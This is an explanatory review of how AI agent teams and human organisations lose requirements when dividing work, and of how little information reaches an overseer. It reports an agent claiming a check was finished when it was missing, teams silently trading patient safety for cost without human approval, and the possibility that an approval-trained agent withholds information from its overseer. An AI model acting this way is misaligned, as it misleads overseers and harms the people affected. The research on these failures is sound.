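Mythos Preview, the most capable of these models, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other, so the encouraging result with Opus 4.5 was not the start of a trend. The test included 28 sepsis patients, so Mythos Preview's gap of 59 points means that its teams missed 16 or 17 more of them than its lone agents did. The set-up also matters. For Opus 4.1, the sepsis gap was about 15 points in the first study and 5 in the second, in which the teams had no peer approval.

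The gap between a lone agent and a team can also be small because the lone agent did badly. On the sepsis job, Sonnet 4.6 was about as safe alone as in a team, but putting one team member in charge of safety raised the team's score by 16 points.

### Two goals that no program could meet

The researchers chose jobs with a built-in conflict. In the follow-up study, the sepsis program had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, where treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. If the program treats n of the 100 test patients, the average cost is

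(4,000n + 500 × (100 − n)) ÷ 100 = 500 + 35n dollars.

The budget therefore allows at most 14 treatments, enough for half of the 28 patients with sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445. The news job's misinformation limit was also impossible to meet with a full list of 50 articles. Only 45 of the 90 test articles were genuine, so at least 10% of the list had to be misinformation, twice the limit.

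The conflicts in these studies were deliberate, so the results cannot show how often dividing ordinary work changes its ethics. Both the lone agent and the team had to decide which goal should give way, so the lone agent did not simply follow instructions that the team broke. In the first study, lone agents running on Opus 4.5 mostly wrote sepsis programs that treated everyone by default. Srinivasan and colleagues take the lone agent's decision as the standard a team should match, because they think it reflects an aligned and fully informed decision-maker, but a hospital with a fixed budget might decide differently.

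The comparison does show that the decision depended on how the work was divided, since the product changed even though the instruction stayed the same. An overseer who liked how a single model balanced cost against safety could give the same instruction to a team of nine and get a different balance without asking for one.

No human overseer took part in either study. The arithmetic above takes a minute, and a real project manager would probably have shown it to the hospital and asked what to do. The experiments don't measure whether a person who received the finished program would have noticed which goal had been compromised, or how hard it would have been to change.

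### Making one agent responsible for the whole

Shen and colleagues mention only briefly that simple reviews did not close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a range of remedies on the two software jobs:

- **Group chat:** all nine agents could post messages and read them.
- **Review:** a separate reviewer, another coder or the manager had to approve each piece. In some versions, the reviewer also had to consider the safety of the whole system.
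- **Shared responsibility:** every coder was personally responsible for the whole system's safety, or had to report any concern to the manager.
- **Safety lead:** one coder was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file, whoever had written it.
- **Safety document:** before dividing the work, the manager wrote down what safety required of the whole system and gave this to every coder.

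None of the reviews reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to think about the whole system, and telling every coder to take responsibility didn't either. For the other remedies, Srinivasan and colleagues estimated the average gain over an unaided team across all five models. The last row shows how much better a lone agent did.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Gain in articles free of misinformation |
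|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |
| Lone agent | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |

Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the document and the lead together restore the lone agent's behaviour. That is true for sepsis, where these teams were more cautious than the lone agent. For news, the combination made up only about two thirds of the difference, and the safety lead alone had almost no effect. In tests on the consultancy job with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead alone raised a team's ethics score above the lone agent's.

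Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to "diffusion of responsibility", psychologists' term for bystanders each leaving an emergency to the others. They had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, discovered that it was harming people, and tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between lone agents and teams on the sepsis job, but 16% on the news job, which was not statistically significant. Unaided teams discovered the misinformation in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% for the harm to sepsis patients.

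The explanation is therefore well supported for sepsis and weak for the other job. Even for sepsis, as Srinivasan and colleagues point out, they only observed who tested and fixed the program and did not assign those behaviours at random, so something else may have caused both the behaviours and the better results.

The safety document seems to work differently. It barely changed how often agents tested the program or found problems, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious within their own module.

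The safety lead can ignore the boundaries between modules and rewrite any of them. The coders who left a problem alone because it was outside their task were following their instructions, and agents that freely changed each other's work would create new dangers. Giving this power to one agent limits the danger, but it also lets that agent decide how to balance safety against cost. In these experiments, one AI agent was the safety lead and another wrote the safety document, and no person approved the decisions of either.

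### Two programmers who cannot see each other's work

The ethics experiments compare teams on aims that are hard to score. Programming experiments give clearer evidence of how much information gets lost between agents, because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on twelve open-source software libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same code. The two features were compatible but usually affected overlapping parts of the program. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. A program then merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features.

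| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents add one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The best pairs succeeded about a quarter of the time, just over half as often as one agent doing the same work. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

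Messages reduced direct clashes between the two agents' changes but made no significant difference to success, although some agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts closely to find out why. In 42% of them, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner would not carry it out. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check to part of the code and later reported it finished, but the check was missing from the merged program. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

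*AECP* (2026) describes a method for teams of coding agents that responds to the first two problems. The method records what each agent has promised and compares the finished code with those promises. This would have caught the missing check, but it would not have helped with the misinformation in the news job if no coder had promised to limit it.

Mert Cemri and colleagues compiled a broader catalogue of failures. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), they sorted 1,642 records of agent teams at work, from seven software frameworks, into 14 types of failure. These types fall into three groups: faults in system design, including the instructions and roles that agents receive; misalignment between agents; and inadequate checking of the result. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in an early version with just over 200 records, the groups accounted for about 42%,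 37% and 21% of failures, respectively.

*LumiMAS* (2025) defines types of failure that include withholding information that others need, disregarding another agent's contributions, and drifting from the intended goal. At least the second occurred in Shen and colleagues' consultancies. Agents working for different people can fail in further ways, such as never discovering that another agent has a skill they need, which *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists under "undiscovered capability".

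Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all these failures, because even sophisticated individuals can fail badly in a poorly designed organisation. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes them on this point.

### Later models and conflicting requests

Results with Claude Opus 4.8 partly support this. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the model on pairs of requests that two people might independently make about the same program. Some pairs are complementary, so the two pieces of code must use a compatible interface. In others, called "contradictory", the obvious ways of meeting the two requests conflict, but one careful piece of code can meet both. For instance, one person wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, another wants an option to reverse the order, and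 both changes affect the same line.

| Who does the work | Both contradictory requests met | Both complementary requests met |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 62% | 86% |
| An orchestrator with a sub-agent for each request | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, told each other's request and able to message | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents at once, able to message | 20% | 63% |
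| Two agents at once, told only that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

The orchestrator's result is the most encouraging for dividing a project. The orchestrator had read both requests and wrote none of the code, yet its sub-agents did almost as well on the contradictory pairs as one agent alone. Three smaller models with downloadable weights lost more from this arrangement, and their average score on those pairs fell from 60% to 46%. Mediratta and colleagues selected requests that would interfere with each other, so the figures don't show how often requests interfere in practice.

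The project managers in the ethics experiments had also read the whole job before dividing it, yet their teams still neglected part of the goal. A likely reason for the difference is that each of Mediratta and colleagues' requests could go to one sub-agent as a complete task, while "Limit misinformation" applied across tasks and was no one's responsibility unless the manager assigned it. Clashes between requests also tend to show up when someone combines the code, but no similar step exposes the problem when a team settles for a cheaper balance in a sepsis program.

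Testing each piece separately did little to make up for missing information. When two agents unaware of each other could each run the tests for their own request, they met both contradictory requests 38% of the time. One agent with all the tests did so 98% of the time. In 58% of the separate agents' failures on contradictory pairs, both halves passed their own tests but no way of combining them passed all the tests. Nearly all of these halves produced conflicts in a standard merge tool, so someone would have noticed the problem. Failures on the complementary pairs were harder to notice. In 53% of them, the halves merged without conflict but were inconsistent about something like a name or the format of the data, much as the halves were in Chacón Sartori's experiment.

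Opus 4.8 agents discussed the relevant issues more often than earlier models had, and in 88% of conversations about contradictory requests they discussed the code they would both need to change. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before starting to edit. When agents worked in turn, seeing a full history of earlier changes raised the share of handovers in which they overwrote their predecessor's work from 15% to 30%. They often did so because they mistook the other person's feature for a failed attempt at their own.

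Ownership helped here too. Once the agents knew each other's requests, most pairs agreed which of them would write the contested code. Those pairs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. In 15% of the conversations, one agent took over both requests and the other withdrew.

Mediratta and colleagues object that letting one agent do everything defeats the purpose of a team, and in a company with thousands of programmers it does. But an overseer may want modules in order to check and replace the parts, and a single agent can build a project in modules. The lone agent in these experiments is closer to that arrangement than any of the teams. Mediratta and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and colleagues of 260 combinations of models and team structures, which found that the benefits of teamwork can shrink as single agents improve. For a clinic's booking system, one agent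 that has read the whole goal may be able to build all four modules. A project too large for one agent still needs someone to decide who is responsible for the requirements that belong to no module.

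## How human organisations fail when they fit the parts together

Companies were dividing up projects too large for one person long before AI agents did, and they often leave some requirements unassigned. Researchers have measured the consequences in aircraft engines, cars and an operating system, and official investigators found similar gaps behind a lost spacecraft and a failed test flight. Some of the causes, but not all, probably apply to AI agents too.

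### Coordination neglect

*Coordination neglect* (Heath and Staudenmayer, 2000) argues that people have poor intuitions about how to organise work. An organisation with a large job has to divide it and then integrate the components, but people think mostly about the dividing, which the paper calls "partition focus". It also describes "component focus", the tendency to concentrate on single parts of a tightly connected system, especially by investing in highly specialised ones. For example, a clinic might respond to long waits by buying a more accurate predictor when the problem is how the scheduler uses the predictions.

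These habits would do less harm if people kept talking while they fitted the parts together. Heath and Staudenmayer argue that people talk too little, and badly, because those who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it (the "curse of knowledge"). Specialists have the most trouble because they also have to translate their knowledge for people in other fields.

In a talk reported by MarketingProfs, Heath described an experiment in which one person taps out a pop song on a desk and another tries to name it. Tappers expect listeners to succeed about half the time, but only one listener in 40 does, because the tapper hears the melody in their head and the listener hears only knocking. Similarly, the builder of the clinic's predictor might think "risk of non-attendance" describes its output clearly. The builder knows that the figure counts late arrivals as absences and assumes that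 each patient gets two reminders, but the label doesn't include either fact.

*Coordination neglect* brings together existing evidence about how people think. *Perspective neglect* (Williams, Lieberman and Amir, 2021) also attributes everyday coordination problems, such as waiting and crowding, to a failure to consider other people's perspectives. Such work makes these habits plausible, but it doesn't show how many connections people miss in a real project or how much harm results.

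### Interfaces that nobody discussed

Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, counted the missed connections in Pratt & Whitney's development of a large commercial aircraft engine. The company had divided the engine into eight systems and 54 components. Each component had its own design team, and six more teams had to make sure the engine worked as a whole.

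Experts on the engine identified 569 interfaces, where one component depended on another, such as on its shape or on the heat and forces it passed on. Sosa and colleagues then asked the teams which other teams they had gone to for technical information during detailed design. For 220 of the interfaces, the team responsible for the dependent component had not consulted the other team directly. An interface counted as strong if it involved several kinds of dependency and had a large effect on how the component worked.

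| Type of interface | Number | No direct consultation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 319 | 150 | 47% |
| Strong | 250 | 70 | 28% |
| All | 569 | 220 | 39% |

When the two teams belonged to different groups, the share rose to 52%. Sosa and colleagues found no significant sign that the most important interfaces, the strong ones, did better than weak ones across these group boundaries. Engineers explained in later interviews that they had mistaken many strong interfaces for weak ones, much as GM's engineers had treated stalling cars as a matter of convenience.

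Teams did not neglect all of the 220 interfaces. Teams in the same group often learned what they needed through a third team, and the six integration teams, which the count leaves out, talked to almost everyone. When teams did miss a weak interface, the engine usually lost only a little performance or durability. The project set industry records for speed and cost.

But two missed interfaces, both strong and between different systems, caused major setbacks. One led to excessive loads that damaged parts in early tests, so the company had to redesign components and rebuild its test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody discovered the problem until the engines were in service, when it cost far more to fix.

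Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent such problems with a requirements document that teams had to update regularly, partly so that they would talk to other groups. In two cases, however, teams saw no need to meet because they were following the stated requirements. A meeting would have revealed loads passing between their components that the document didn't mention. A written interface can therefore discourage teams from having the discussions that would show it is incomplete.

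In 74 of the 423 links between component teams, the teams consulted each other where the experts had listed no interface. Many of these exchanges between teams working on different systems concerned real connections that the experts had overlooked, and some engineers knew where to look because they had worked on earlier engines. For the next engine, Pratt & Whitney made dedicated teams responsible for effects that cross many components, such as the loads that spread through an engine when a fan blade breaks off.

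The study covers one engine at one company, and Sosa and colleagues don't claim that the percentages hold elsewhere.

### Does poor coordination make products worse?

*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) tested whether the organisation behind a piece of software predicts its failures. The researchers used company records to calculate eight measures for each of 3,404 program files in Microsoft's Windows Vista, which contained more than 50 million lines of code. The measures included how many engineers had edited the file, how many of them had since left the company, and how many parts of the organisation had each made more than a tenth of the edits. Another was how far down the hierarchy there was a manager whose staff had made more than three quarters of the edits.

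Nagappan and colleagues used the eight measures in a statistical model to predict which files would be prone to failure in the six months after release. They compared this model with five others based on more common kinds of evidence.

| Evidence used by the model | Share of failure-prone files found | Share of flagged files that were failure-prone |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 84.0% | 86.2% |
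| Amount of change to the code | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Dependencies between files | 69.9% | 74.4% |
| Complexity of the code | 66.0% | 79.3% |
| Bugs found before release | 62.9% | 73.8% |
| Share of the code covered by tests | 54.4% | 83.8% |

For every 100 failure-prone files, the organisational model found 84 and raised about 13 false alarms. The model based on test coverage raised about 11 false alarms but found only 54. Who had worked on a file, and how Microsoft had organised those people, predicted failure better than the complexity of the code or the thoroughness of its tests.

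This doesn't prove that scattered responsibility causes failures. Difficult code may attract engineers from many teams and then fail because it is difficult. One of the eight measures, the number of edits, is also a poor measure of organisation. But it can't explain the whole advantage, because the model based on code changes used the same count and did worse.

*The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2010) measured coordination at a major car company. It used engineering change orders, the company's records of its design work, to reconstruct which subsystems of a vehicle were connected and which engineers had communicated. A subsystem had a "coordination deficit" if engineers communicated too little about its technical connections relative to the extent of those connections. Subsystems with larger deficits later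 needed more warranty repairs.

The effect seems modest. In Gokpinar and colleagues' analysis of the 2006 model year, the average subsystem scored 4.5 for warranty repairs. Their estimates imply that a coordination deficit one standard deviation larger goes with a score about 0.17 (4%) higher. But the analysis adjusts for the previous year's repairs, so it may leave out much of the harm from coordination problems that persist from year to year.

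Hopp gives a rougher estimate in the trade publication Reliable Plant. He attributes about 20% of design problems to inadequate communication and the same share to individual engineers' mistakes. Managers in the industry told him that design causes about 40% of their quality problems and manufacturing the rest, so poor communication in design would account for about 8% of all quality problems.

Subsystems of medium complexity had the most defects. Hopp's explanation is that everyone knows the complex ones will be difficult and pays attention to them, while the simple ones need little coordination. The clinic's manager could make the same mistake by watching the predictor, which looks more sophisticated, and ignoring the reminder service, even though it changes who turns up.

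### Conway's law

Pratt & Whitney's component teams formed eight groups, one for each of the engine's eight systems. The computer scientist Melvin Conway would have expected this. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argues that an organisation's designs copy its own communication structure. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Some group designed each part of the system.
2. If two parts communicate, the groups that designed them must have agreed on an interface.
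3. If two parts don't communicate, their designers had nothing to agree on.
4. A map of the connections in the system therefore matches a map of the communication between its designers.

Parts designed by the same group merge into a single point on the second map. In Conway's simplest example, a research organisation had eight programmers to write two compilers, which are programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. Five people worked on the compiler for the language COBOL, and it ran in five phases. Three worked on the one for ALGOL, and it ran in three.

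Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected his paper because he had not proved his thesis. The reviewers had a point, as Conway admits in a footnote that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as a meaningful negotiation. Step 2 also fails for connections that nobody designed. Vibration passes between engine parts whether or not the engineers have met, and the clinic's reminders affect the predictor's accuracy although no data passes between the two modules. Conway's argument covers only the interfaces that people agree on, so it does not explain the costly surprises at Pratt & Whitney, which came from connections that people had not discussed.

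Conway also makes a less famous point that is more useful to an overseer. Whoever organises a design team has already made some of the design decisions, because the team can't effectively pursue a design that requires communication between people who have no way to communicate. Each further delegation narrows the range of possible designs. If the clinic's orchestrator gives prediction and reminders to sub-agents that can't exchange messages, neither is likely to suggest sending extra reminders to the patients most at risk of missing an appointment, so the manager probably won't get a chance to approve or reject that idea.

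### Organisations that don't mirror their products

The evidence for Conway's law is stronger in firms and industries than in open collaborative projects. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of the hypothesis that ties between people match the technical dependencies in their work. The ties included communication, shared workplaces and a common employer. Of the studies that described existing firms and industries, 70% strongly supported the hypothesis, 22% partly supported it and 8% did not support it. But 56% of the descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, most of which produced software, did not support it.

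Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to save attention. If Bob's task depends on Alice's, and Carol's depends on neither, Bob and Alice need to keep in touch and Carol can work undisturbed. This works while the dependencies stay the same. But a firm that concentrates on its current architecture can fall into a "trap" and miss a competitor's new way of connecting the parts, the kind of change Henderson and Clark studied.

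Open projects suggest that people can coordinate without such close ties. *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2010), an earlier version of the review, calls one way of doing this "actionable transparency". Roughly, contributors can see the shared design and act on what they see, so they depend less on someone telling them about a problem. AI agents that work on the same set of files are in a similar position. For example, the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments could change any coder's file.

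Visibility alone isn't enough, though. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents who could see the full history of earlier changes overwrote one another's work more often. The review's figures also need careful interpretation because they count studies, not organisations. Mirroring is common among firms, but that doesn't show that it improves their products.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

The engineers at Pratt & Whitney missed connections that their documents left out, but NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of a failure at a connection the project had documented correctly.

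The spacecraft periodically fired small thrusters to help control its orientation, and each firing pushed it slightly off its path. Lockheed Martin, which had built the orbiter, supplied ground software that calculated the size of each push, and navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the results to work out where the spacecraft was going. According to the report that NASA's investigation board published that November, the interface specification required the results in newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the program gave them in pound-seconds.

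One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so a push of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 1, and the navigation software read it as 1 newton-second. That reading would have been correct if the file had met the specification. The small errors added up over the nine-month journey. The navigators had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars, but it came within about 57 kilometres, and the board put the lowest survivable altitude at 80 kilometres.

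People had several chances to notice the problem. Formatting errors made the files unusable for the first four months of the flight. Within about a week of the repair in April, the navigators could see that the files understated the thrusters' effect. The thrusters were also firing 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The board found that the navigators didn't know this spacecraft well, and that the team used email to sort out conflicting data when it should have used the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies. The navigators did not get their concerns across to the engineers who operated the spacecraft or to the project's managers.

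In Meyer's terms, the supplier broke a postcondition and nobody at the boundary checked it. Comparing the entries with one thruster firing of known size would have revealed the error. Checking only that each entry was a plausible number would not have, because a value too small by a factor of 4.45 can still be plausible. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the program from end to end.

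This was an easier problem than the clinic's double-booking threshold, because the right answer was already written down. Even so, an overseer who had only read and approved the interface specification would not have known whether the program followed it.

### Starliner's clock

In December 2019 Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on an uncrewed test flight to the International Space Station. The capsule was supposed to set its mission clock by the clock in its Atlas V rocket, but it read the time too early, which left its own clock about 11 hours off. After leaving the rocket, it behaved as if it were at a different stage of the mission. It missed the engine burn that should have put it into orbit and wasted fuel on small corrections. Ground controllers got it into a safe orbit, but it could no longer reach the station and landed two days after launch.

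While the capsule was in orbit, engineers checked the rest of the software and found a second fault. Before landing, Starliner discards its service module, the section that carries most of its engines. The software had the wrong instructions for the module's thrusters, so they could have driven the module back into the capsule. Boeing sent up a correction a few hours before landing. In February 2020, NASA said an independent review team had found that Boeing's tests should have detected both faults before the flight.

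Boeing had tested the mission in segments. John Mulholland, the programme manager, told reporters that a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and that the team had thought it more logical to test shorter pieces many times. A joint test with the rocket's manufacturer stopped at the capsule's separation from the rocket. Mulholland acknowledged that a longer test would have shown the capsule missing its burn. Tests of the later segments presumably began with the clock set correctly, so they could not reveal that it would be wrong by the end of the previous segment.

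The test of the service module had a similar gap. Engineers used an emulator, a program that imitates the thruster controller, because the real controller was in use elsewhere, and the emulator did not expose the mistake. One of the review team's 80 recommendations was to run an end-to-end test of the mission before every flight, with as much of the real hardware as possible.

A 25-hour test is a small burden compared with a failed spaceflight, but some systems have no equivalent test. The clinic could run all four modules together on last year's appointments in one night. This would reveal a wrong clock or a mismatched unit, but not how patients would respond to a new pattern of reminders, because last year's patients were responding to the old one.

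NASA investigated both missions because they had gone wrong, so these cases can't show how often separately tested parts fail to fit together. Many products with separately built parts work well.

### Firms that know more than they make

Aircraft engine manufacturers buy important parts of their engines from other companies, and the parts usually fit. In 2001, Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt published a study of how these firms manage this, subtitled "Why Do Firms Know More Than They Make?" They studied engine control systems, which had changed from mechanical devices to digital electronics. The engine makers left much of the detailed design and production to suppliers but kept their own experts in the technology.

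According to the paper, the firms need the extra knowledge to integrate the product. This matters most when the technologies in a product improve at different speeds, or when its parts affect one another unpredictably. If neither is true, a firm can more safely buy a component by its specification alone. In their review, Colfer and Baldwin similarly recommend "partial mirroring" for industries where technology changes quickly, meaning that a firm should understand more of the product than it builds. They also found that firms can handle close technical dependencies with outside suppliers if they build strong working relationships.

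This is good evidence that organisations can divide work without a failure like the Mars Climate Orbiter's. But it doesn't support overseeing a project through its interfaces alone, because the successful firms paid people to understand modules that others were building. That gave up some of the savings expected from dividing the work. Integrators also miss some problems, as Pratt & Whitney's six integration teams did.

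An integrator at the clinic would need to know how reminders change attendance and how the threshold changes waiting times, but would not have to write the code for either. The manager could learn this, hire someone who knows it or give the job to another AI agent. In the last case, the manager would also depend on that agent to recognise which effects matter.

### Which causes apply to AI agents

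Organisations sometimes fail because people don't want to do what the organisation needs, and sometimes because people don't know how their work affects everyone else's. *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm* (2010), a post on the economics blog Organizations and Markets, calls the first motivation problems and the second coordination problems. It argues that researchers have neglected coordination, although there are many examples of highly motivated people failing at it. Coordination problems are more likely than motivation problems to carry over to AI agents.

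The problem of missing context almost certainly carries over to AI agents. An orchestrator that has read the whole goal may give instructions that are clear to it but not to its sub-agents, just as a person tapping out a song hears the tune while listeners hear only taps. Human engineers can make up for a thin specification with what they remember or overhear, whereas a sub-agent may have only its instructions and the files it can open. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, pairs of agents did much better when each knew the other's request from the start.

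Experience is part of this context. An average of 31 engineers worked on each Vista file that had existed in an earlier version of Windows. About half of them had written code for earlier versions, but only two had worked on the same file in Windows Server 2003, the release before Vista. A new AI agent has no such history unless someone has recorded it and the agent reads the record.

Unattended interfaces should carry over to AI agents too, because they depend on how the work is divided. The limit on misinformation in Shen and colleagues' news experiment was in much the same position as the unlisted loads in the engine. AI agents may do worse than people here. Pratt & Whitney's engineers found some of the missing interfaces by asking questions that no document required. A sub-agent told to rely only on its interface has less reason to ask such questions, and may have nobody to ask.

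Career concerns and rivalry are less likely to carry over. Conway blamed them for much bad design. He observed that managers make their teams too large because their prestige depends on the size of their budgets. In one of his examples, a manager chooses between a new, small contractor with an attractive, cheap proposal and a more expensive conventional firm. If the small contractor fails, people will accuse the manager of mismanagement, but if the conventional firm does, they will conclude that the problem was hard.

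An AI orchestrator has no department to protect, so it could merge two modules or dismiss half its sub-agents without hurting anyone's career. Conway thought organisations should be flexible because the first design is almost never the best, and a team of agents can reorganise in seconds. But the people who sell and manage the agents still have budgets and reputations to protect, and agents that work for different companies may have conflicting goals. Training can also produce behaviour that looks like office politics, such as the deference to colleagues in Shen et al.'s consultancies.

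Communicating takes less effort for AI agents than for people, but it still takes some. Sixty human teams can't hold regular meetings between every pair. Agents can exchange that many messages quickly, and copies of the same model don't have to translate between professional vocabularies. But the recipients still have to read the messages and act on them, and Khatua's and Mediratta's teams both found that agents often fail to do so.

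The engine study also suggests that the time and effort a meeting took were only part of the problem. Engineers skipped some of the most important conversations because they thought the interface was minor or the requirements already covered it, and easier communication would not have changed their minds. Researchers could fairly easily check whether AI agents make the same mistake, because the agents' logs record every message. They could list the interfaces in a finished program, as Sosa and colleagues did for the engine, and count how many the responsible agents ever discussed.

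## What reaches the overseer: reports, reviews and approvals

The logs of a team of AI agents may record every message, but the clinic's manager is unlikely to read them. The manager sees a monthly report, a summary from the orchestrator and occasional requests for approval. Whether the manager notices a departure from the goal depends on what the people and agents who prepared these documents left out.

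### Conclusions without their evidence

In most organisations, each level passes its conclusions upward without the evidence behind them. March and Simon (1958), in *Organizations*, called this "uncertainty absorption". The people above can't easily check the conclusions and mostly have to accept them, so discretion moves to whoever writes the summary.

Suppose 1,000 patients visit the clinic in a month. The 900 who don't need an interpreter wait 5 minutes on average, and the 100 who need one wait 32 minutes.

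| Source | What it passes on |
|---|---|
| Scheduler | 1,000 waiting times, each with the patient's language |
| Management report | Average wait 7.7 minutes, target 10 minutes |
| Orchestrator's summary | Waiting times are on target |

Every line is true, but by choosing a single average, the report's builder decided that the gap between 5 and 32 minutes did not need the manager's attention. That was a value judgment, and the manager can't discover it by reading the summary more carefully.

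Reports leave out doubts in the same way. The predictor's builder may know that the risk figure for new patients is based on only 40 appointments, but the report gives it to the same number of decimal places as every other figure.

A report is meant to leave out some detail, since a manager who went through all 1,000 waiting times would be doing the report builder's job. Leaving out detail does harm when the person summarising doesn't know which differences the reader would care about.

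### Formal and real authority

The manager can overrule anything in the report, but this formal authority doesn't guarantee real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models what real authority depends on.

In their model, a principal and an agent can carry out one of several projects, or none. For the clinic, the principal is the manager, the agent is a module's builder, and each "project" is a different way of building the module. The projects look alike until somebody makes the effort to find out what they would bring, and some are bad enough that nobody should pick one blindly. If the principal learns the payoffs, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent learns them, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because she expects it to be better than nothing and has no basis for choosing another. Before the cost of her effort, the principal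 can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B,

where

- E is the probability that the principal learns the payoffs;
- B is what she gains from her favourite project;
- e is the probability that the agent learns the payoffs;
- α, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the share of B she gets on average from the agent's favourite.

The principal has formal authority throughout, but in the second term the agent has the real authority.

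If the principal doesn't look into the projects, she can still expect e·α·B, so looking gains her only (1 − αe)·B. This gain shrinks as the agent becomes more capable or more closely aligned with her, so a sensible principal checks better agents less. Passi and Singh make the related practical point that highly reliable AI agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent.

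Aghion and Tirole then give the principal m agents with similar tasks. The cost of her effort depends on her total attention, m × E, and she adds attention until the marginal cost equals the marginal gain, (1 − αe)·B. That gain doesn't depend on the number of agents. So if e stays the same, her total attention does too, and adding agents leaves less of it for each one.

Suppose B is $1,000 per module, e is 0.9, α is 0.8, and the manager's total attention is 1.6, so they understand 1.6 modules on average.

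| Modules | E | Chance that the builder's proposal stands | Manager's expected gain per module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 54% | $832 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 72% | $776 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 81% | $748 |

The manager loses little money in this example because the builders' proposals are worth 80% as much as the manager's own choices. But much more of the real authority shifts to the builders, who decide about four times out of five when there are 16 modules.

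The extra modules in this example are extra work. If the orchestrator only splits one module into two, and each half matters half as much and takes half the effort to understand, E stays the same. The split lowers E only to the extent that the new interface also takes effort to understand.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best-run firm always gives its managers slightly too much to supervise, because agents try harder to find good projects when they expect less interference. AI agents presumably work just as hard when a person might overrule them, so their overseers can't count on this benefit from overload.

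The model also suggests that a principal's right to overrule her agent can reduce what he tells her. When his aims differ enough from hers, he does better by withholding information that would make it easier for her to investigate. An AI agent rewarded in training for getting its work approved could have a similar incentive.

In the model, the principal always knows that there is a decision to make, which is too optimistic for the clinic. If the manager has never heard of a choice, such as the double-booking threshold, E is zero no matter how much time the manager has.

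### Looking at one choice in ten

An overseer who doesn't know where the important choices are might inspect some at random. As an illustration, suppose a project contains 1,000 choices that no specification mentions, 20 of them matter to the overseer, and the overseer inspects a random 10%. Each important choice has a 90% chance of escaping inspection, so the chance of seeing none of the 20 is about

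0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

On average the overseer sees two of the important choices and misses 18. They could estimate from the two in their sample of 100 that the project contains about 20. That might persuade them to look further, but they still wouldn't know which of the remaining choices are important.

The calculation also assumes that the overseer recognises every important choice they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding none rises to about 36%, and they miss 19 on average.

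### More changes than reviewers can read

Software companies already depend on a check like the overseer's. Before a proposed code change, called a pull request, takes effect, another engineer usually reviews it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened to this check at one company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

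The company roughly reached its target after ten months, when it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
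| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together these figures imply that people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, while the number with no human comment roughly quadrupled. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment doubled. This looks much like the fixed attention in Aghion and Tirole's model.

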